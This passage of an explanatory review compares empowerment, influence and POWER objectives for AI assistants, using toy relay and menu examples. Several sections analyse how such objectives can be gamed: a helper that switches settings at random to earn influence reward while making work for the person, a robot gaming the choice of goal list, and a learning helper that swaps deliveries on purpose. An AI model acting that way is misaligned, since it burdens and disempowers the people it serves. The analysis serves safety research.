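If the two outcomes are swapped, a person who pursues the first goal gets the second, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, and both capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0. The same is true for any number of goals, as long as every outcome is moved to a different goal. Any measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal will have the same value before and after the change. Reddy and colleagues had made a similar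 point about scrambled keyboards. The commenter's encrypting box combines this problem with that of the toggle board.

This result assumes that the person keeps acting as they did before the swap. Someone who noticed the swap would ask for the opposite of what they wanted, and their capability would return to 0.9. Individual power therefore penalises a confusing interface only if the robot's model of the person includes the confusion. Most people would work out a swap of two outcomes after a try or two, but a scrambled keyboard would take them much longer, and they might never work out an encrypting box.

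### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations. Each had eight actions and five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. The simulated person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The four quantities were in the predicted order every time. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

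The situations came in 1,000 groups of 50. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best situation in 57.8% of groups, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison with a coin flip understates the agreement. The situation with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Individual power ranks these situations in the same order as the floor, and it agreed with empowerment on how to order about 79% of pairs.

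Empowerment is thus a fairly good stand-in for the ability to reach goals when everything a person can affect is something they might want. The researchers stress that the simulation includes no useless toggles or scrambled outcomes. It also covers only a single step, and agreement between the two measures fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest one practical use for the theory, which is to monitor how much power the users of a working system keep. A second lower bound on goal revelation needs only two averages from its logs, how often people reach the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals a typical session meets. Suppose there are ten goals, people reach theirs 80% of the time, and a session meets two goals on average. Chance alone would then give a success rate of 20%, and the bound is

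0.8 log₂ (0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

The bound is also positive, at 0.32 bits, if people never reach their goal but sessions still meet two other goals, so the success rate has to be checked separately. But users care about the success rate itself, and anyone who can compute the bound already knows that rate. The researchers advise against training a system on this score because doing so would make the score unreliable as a measurement.

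### What the goal-based measure costs

Individual power avoids favoring the toggle board only because the list of goals leaves out the toggles. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires every state to belong to some goal and, so that no one has to choose a list, allows each state to be its own goal. With that option, individual power again rates the toggle board above the hub and four rooms. The person can reach 64 arrangements of the toggles in three steps, which gives 6 bits of individual power, compared with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for the hub and rooms.

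Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter, and the level of detail affects the result. If the list has a separate goal for each of 64 hot drinks but only one for leaving the building, a robot that can either repair the drinks machine or unlock the front door will repair the machine. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot can game the choice of list. The designer still needs a good idea of what people in general care about, though not of which goal a particular person has. Needing that general knowledge is part of what Cannell hoped to avoid.

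The other drawback is that the approach needs a model of how people would pursue each goal, including goals they don't hold. Nobody can directly check the predictions about those goals against a person's behaviour, because the person never pursues them. The theorems apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, making the robot prone to wishful thinking.

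In the menu example, suppose the robot assumes β = 5 for a person whose real value is 3. It offers 147 options and calculates that the person has 5.2 bits of power. The person actually picks the option they want 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than half of what a menu of 19 options would have given them.

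## One situation scored under different models of the other agent

A robot that overestimates how well people choose will offer them too many options, even if its formula for power is sound. Such a mistake matters more under some objectives than others. The relay is simple enough that we can compare the objectives by hand.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want a parcel delivered on the left or on the right, and presses a button for one side. A helper is set to deliver to the chosen side, to the opposite side, or always to the left. One kind of person doesn't notice the setting and always presses the button for the side they want. Another kind sees the setting and presses whichever button brings the parcel to the side they want, if either does.

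| Measure | Helper passes | Helper swaps | Helper always delivers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals reached if the person doesn't notice | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Goals reached if the person adjusts | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Individual power if the person doesn't notice (bits) | 1 | −∞ | 0 |
| Individual power if the person adjusts (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

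This calculation of individual power uses ζ = 2, no penalty for delay, and left and right as the only goals. When the swap goes unnoticed, the person can reach neither goal, so their power is the logarithm of zero, which is taken as minus infinity.

Empowerment and goal revelation each have the same value whether or not the person notices the setting. A helper that maximises either one has no reason to prefer passing to swapping, even for someone who never notices. Effective empowerment is also 1, 1 and 0 bits as long as the person's wishes are evenly split. If the person always wanted the parcel on the left and never noticed the setting, effective empowerment would be zero under all three settings, and a helper that maximised it would have no reason to avoid any of them.

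### What the helper gains by switching at random

The influence reward depends on the response model differently. Suppose the person's goal stays fixed at left while the helper flips a coin to choose between passing and swapping.

| Result of random switching | Person doesn't notice | Person adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's influence on the button pressed (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Helper's influence on the delivery (bits) | 1 | 0 |
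| Goals reached | 50% | 100% |

A person who doesn't notice the switching presses left every time, so the helper has no influence on their action, even though the switching ruins half of their deliveries. A person who adjusts presses left when the helper passes and right when it swaps. The helper then gets a reward of log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit in each setting, although the parcel arrives on the left either way. The reward is zero when the switching does harm and at its maximum when the switching only makes work for the person. A helper that always passed the choice on would get no reward with either person.

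Transfer empowerment measures the helper's effect on what the person senses, so it gives the opposite result if the person sees only where the parcel lands. It is 1 bit with the person who doesn't notice and 0 with the one who adjusts. If the helper can also choose to deliver left regardless, and the adjusting person wants right, transfer empowerment returns to 1 bit. This holds even if the helper never uses that option, because transfer empowerment counts what the helper could do.

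Suppose now that checking the setting takes some effort, which the person minds less than losing half the value of a correct delivery. There are then two Nash equilibria. In the first, the helper switches at random and the person checks every time. A person who stopped checking would lose half of their deliveries, and a helper that stopped switching would lose its bit. In the second, which is better for the person, the helper always passes the choice on and the person never checks. The helper would gain nothing by switching, because the person would not react, and the person would gain nothing by checking. Even if the helper correctly assumed an equilibrium, it would still not know which one to expect.

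The helper also needs to know what the person's response depends on. If it can read the person's policy, including the goal, it calculates 1 bit of influence over the adjusting person. A predictor without information about the goal predicts left and right presses with equal probability under both settings, so it calculates 0 bits. If the goal stays the same for many deliveries, a predictor with memory could infer the goal from earlier presses.

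### A response model that makes the goal-based measure fail

Individual power is the only one of these measures in bits that distinguishes passing from an unnoticed swap, because it includes a model of how the person pursues each goal. Errors in that model can therefore make the measure inaccurate.

Let p be the probability, according to the helper's model, that the person presses the button they need. Passing the choice on then gives the person

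log₂ (p² + p²) = 1 + 2 log₂ p bits,

while always delivering left gives log₂ (1² + 0²) = 0 bits. Passing scores higher only if p is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the helper assumes that people press buttons at random, p is 0.5 and passing scores −1 bit. The helper then always delivers left, and a person who never makes mistakes gets what they want half the time instead of always.

Empowerment assigns 1 bit to passing for every value of p, so it avoids this error. With ζ = 1, the threshold for individual power would fall from 0.71 to 0.5. The difference comes from the preference for reliable goals. When p is between 0.5 and 0.71, this preference would lead the helper to choose a guaranteed left delivery over a setting that would serve the person better on average.

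### Where each case gets its response model

The cases differ widely in how they predict the other agent.

| Case | Source of the response model | Problem when the other agent learns or acts strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in Shah and colleagues | An equilibrium of random actions when scoring a state, and no action at all when choosing a move | Others steer deliberately, and there may be several equilibria |
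| Game characters in Guckelsberger and colleagues | A player who acts at random, and enemies with a known rule | A player can bait the character repeatedly without changing its predictions |
| Basic influence reward in Jaques and colleagues | Access to the other agent's network | Correct for the present policy, but silent on how training will change it |
| Independent agents in Jaques and colleagues | A learned predictor | Predictions lag behind a partner that is still learning |
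| MAGIC, by Yu and colleagues | Teammates' current policies and a learned model of the game | No prediction of how teammates will change their policies |
| AvE, by Du and colleagues | A person who acts at random | No account of growing skill or of habits formed around the assistant |
| ESR | Records of the person and assistant together | Old records describe how the person used to respond |
| Empower, the coding assistant | A language model's prediction of the next token | Programmers may write differently because of the assistant |
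| *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | A randomly moving bystander when scoring empowerment, and a path-planning one in the simulation | Neither version learns to avoid or resist the assistant |
| *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* | A model of how people pursue each goal | People may misrepresent their abilities to get more help |

Access to the other agent's network gives the most accurate predictions, but a designer has it only for artificial agents, and usually only in training. The influence reward can therefore be exact among agents that one team trains together, while assistants for people have to rely on cruder models. The easiest is to assume random behaviour. This is fairly harmless for a measure such as empowerment, which doesn't depend on what the person wants, but it can still lead to wrong predictions about other people nearby. A randomly moving bystander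 probably explains why empowerment assistants froze people less often than assistants that pursued their user's goal.

Most of these models describe the other agent as it is now or was in the past. LOLA, which Jaques and colleagues mention but did not use, is an exception. A LOLA agent predicts how its behaviour will change what other agents learn and accounts for this when it updates its policy. In the relay, such a helper might foresee that a person who keeps encountering swaps will start to check. The influence reward would then give it a reason to swap before it had any influence, so better prediction would make its behaviour worse.

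*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* models people who can respond to the robot's past actions but don't choose their behaviour as the best reply to its policy, which they can't observe. People could still gain by understating their power. Suppose two people each have 2 bits of power and the robot can give one of them another bit. If the first person pretends to have only 1 bit, the formula with ξ = 1 gives a total of 1 for helping that person and about 0.68 for helping the other, so the robot helps the pretender. The aversion to inequality creates this incentive, and a model in which people never plan around the robot's policy gives the robot no reason to check for pretence.

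The model also averages over the goals that other people might have when it estimates what one person can achieve. In an office where everybody wants the lift at nine, this could lead a robot to overestimate how quickly each person can get one, because the average includes cases where colleagues want to stay at their desks.

Heitzig and Potham also point out that a robot's predictions can change the behaviour they describe. If the robot predicts that someone will ignore a new option and therefore never offers it, the person never uses it, and the prediction looks correct. They suggest using the model to predict what people would do if the robot had acted differently, but they have not tested whether this solves the problem.

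### POWER in games with several players

Alexander Turner's POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word, measures how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals. For one agent choosing an action a, it is

POWER = average over reward functions r of ( max over a of r(a) ).

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended this to several players. These are the screen names of Jacob Stavrianos and Turner. Each player has a type, which sets their goal, and a strategy, which says how they act for each type. If σ is the full list of strategies, player i's POWER is

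POWER(i, σ) = average over tᵢ of ( max over aᵢ of f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ),

where tᵢ is the player's type, σ₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, and f is the reward the player can expect from action aᵢ against those strategies. The definition therefore gives a player no fixed amount of POWER in a game. The amount depends on what the others are doing.

Turner had first considered a stricter definition, the ability to get what you want even against everyone else's best efforts. In the relay, a person facing a determined opponent could guarantee only a one-half chance of success, by pressing buttons at random. That figure would stay at one half even if the actual helper were passing on every choice, so it would not reflect the person's present situation.

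The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. A player's POWER equals their expected reward plus whatever they could gain by changing only their own strategy. The expected rewards add up to c, so

total POWER = c + total of what each player could gain by switching alone.

None of those gains can be negative, because a player can always keep their present strategy. The total is therefore at least c, and it equals c exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching. midco and TurnTrout give the example of two chess beginners, who can both have the power to win because each plays badly enough to lose to a perfect reply.

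The relay becomes such a game if the helper is a rival who scores a point whenever the person fails, so that c = 1. The rival sees the button but not the goal. In the original definition, a player's reward can depend only on that player's own type. Here the rival's reward also depends on the person's goal, but the same proof works without changes.

| Rival's strategy | Person's strategy | Person's success rate | Person's POWER | Rival's POWER | Total |
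|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Press the wanted side | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always left | Press the wanted side | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Swap | Press the wanted side | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always left | Press at random | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. In the third row, the person fails every time but has full POWER, because they would always succeed if they pressed the other button. POWER measures how well the player's best action would do against the others' actual strategies, whether or not the player knows those strategies. It therefore resembles individual power for a person who always adjusts, and like empowerment, it doesn't change after an unnoticed swap.

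midco and TurnTrout suggest that total POWER tends to fall as players improve, and that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. The theorem supports this for players who reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that each improvement lowers the total. The second and third rows are a counterexample. When the rival moves from always delivering left to swapping, its success rate rises from 50% to 100%. But the person's POWER also rises, from 0.5 to 1, because a consistent swap is easy to exploit once the person discovers it.

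Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of the post, found it odd that collective POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that making a changing total look constant would be misleading, and that the ability to exploit other people's mistakes is a real form of power. Another reader, adamShimi, pointed out that the definition creates a new problem of working out what strategies the others are following. This is the problem of finding a response model, which the post doesn't address.

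The original post also conjectures that players with identical rewards all have their best-case POWER. This needs a further condition. Suppose two people each get a point only if both push a heavy door. If neither pushes, neither can gain by pushing alone, so both have zero POWER, although each would have 1 in the best case. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, places constant-sum games and games with identical rewards at opposite ends of a range, and conjectures that POWER becomes scarcer as players' interests diverge. The door example suggests that the players' ability to coordinate matters too.

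Turner has since become more critical of an assumption behind this work, that reward functions specify an AI's goals. In a note on his copy of Stavrianos's post, he calls this a misconception, since rewards shape a system during training and need not be what it pursues afterwards. The theorem is unaffected because it concerns payoffs in a game, but using it to predict that trained systems will compete for POWER requires a separate argument about what those systems pursue.

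### Evidence on errors in models of partners

Little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how such errors distort empowerment or influence. The most relevant comparison of models of people comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose Minecraft assistant infers its user's goal. They trained assistants with eight models of a person and also tested each assistant with the other models. Assistants did worst when their simulated partner had learned to build through PPO or AlphaZero, which train an agent to score well. They did best with piKL, a model that combines planning with imitation of recorded players.

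An assistant that practises with a highly efficient partner may learn to rely on efficiency that people don't have. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated people in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, who plan paths and always head for their goals. The comparison doesn't show how large the effect would be for an empowerment objective, which uses the person's behaviour differently.

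People also change after an assistant has modelled them correctly. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses which features of a case a person should consider. Each feature has a true weight a, while the person gives it weight h, and the person's misjudgement costs (a − h)². If the algorithm's estimate of h is wrong by ε, its estimate of this cost is wrong by up to

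2ε|a − h| + ε².

For example, if a is 1, h is 0.5 and the algorithm estimates h as 0.4, it predicts a cost of 0.36 instead of 0.25. If it starts with the correct estimate of 0.5, but the person learns from experience and h rises to 0.8, the real cost falls to 0.04. An algorithm that never updates its estimate still predicts 0.25. Its error is now 0.21, nearly twice the 0.11 caused by the wrong initial estimate. An assistant with an outdated model like this could keep steering someone away from information they have learned to use well.

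Some errors cancel out in MAGIC, because its influence score is the distance between two predicted futures. If both predictions are off by the same amount in the same direction, the distance is still correct. If each is off by up to 0.1 in an unknown direction, the distance can be wrong by up to 0.2. That error is small for an action that moves a teammate by 1, but larger than the entire effect of an action that moves a teammate by 0.1. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that their model needs to preserve only the differences between futures. When they added enough noise to destroy those differences, agents did worse than with no influence reward.

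That test disturbed predictions about the game, but the teammates' policies were still known. Errors in predicting a person's reactions are less likely to cancel. The assistant has usually seen how the person responds to its normal behaviour but has to guess how they would respond to anything else, so the error affects only one of the two futures.

One way to reduce errors about other agents is to use what they actually did. In an experiment in *Look Back* (2026), several agents each choose a number to match a private target, and all receive the same reward,

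r = −Σ over agents of (target − choice)².

With ten agents, nine of the ten terms in the reward come from the other agents, so an agent can hardly tell whether its own choice was good. An ordinary learned model has to predict those nine terms. A counterfactual model uses their observed values and estimates only how the reward would have changed if the agent had chosen differently.

This works because nobody in the experiment reacts to anyone else's choice. In the relay, such a counterfactual model would keep the person's button press fixed while changing the setting. It would calculate no influence on the person who adjusts, and would wrongly predict that a swap sends that person's parcel to the wrong side.

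When a measure comes with a guarantee, a limit on the model's error would show how much of the guarantee still holds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this as future work. Their formula gives a guarantee of 0.531 bits of goal revelation for a person who reaches either of two goals 90% of the time. If the true rate could be as low as 85%, the guarantee falls to 0.39 bits, so an error of five percentage points removes more than a quarter of it.
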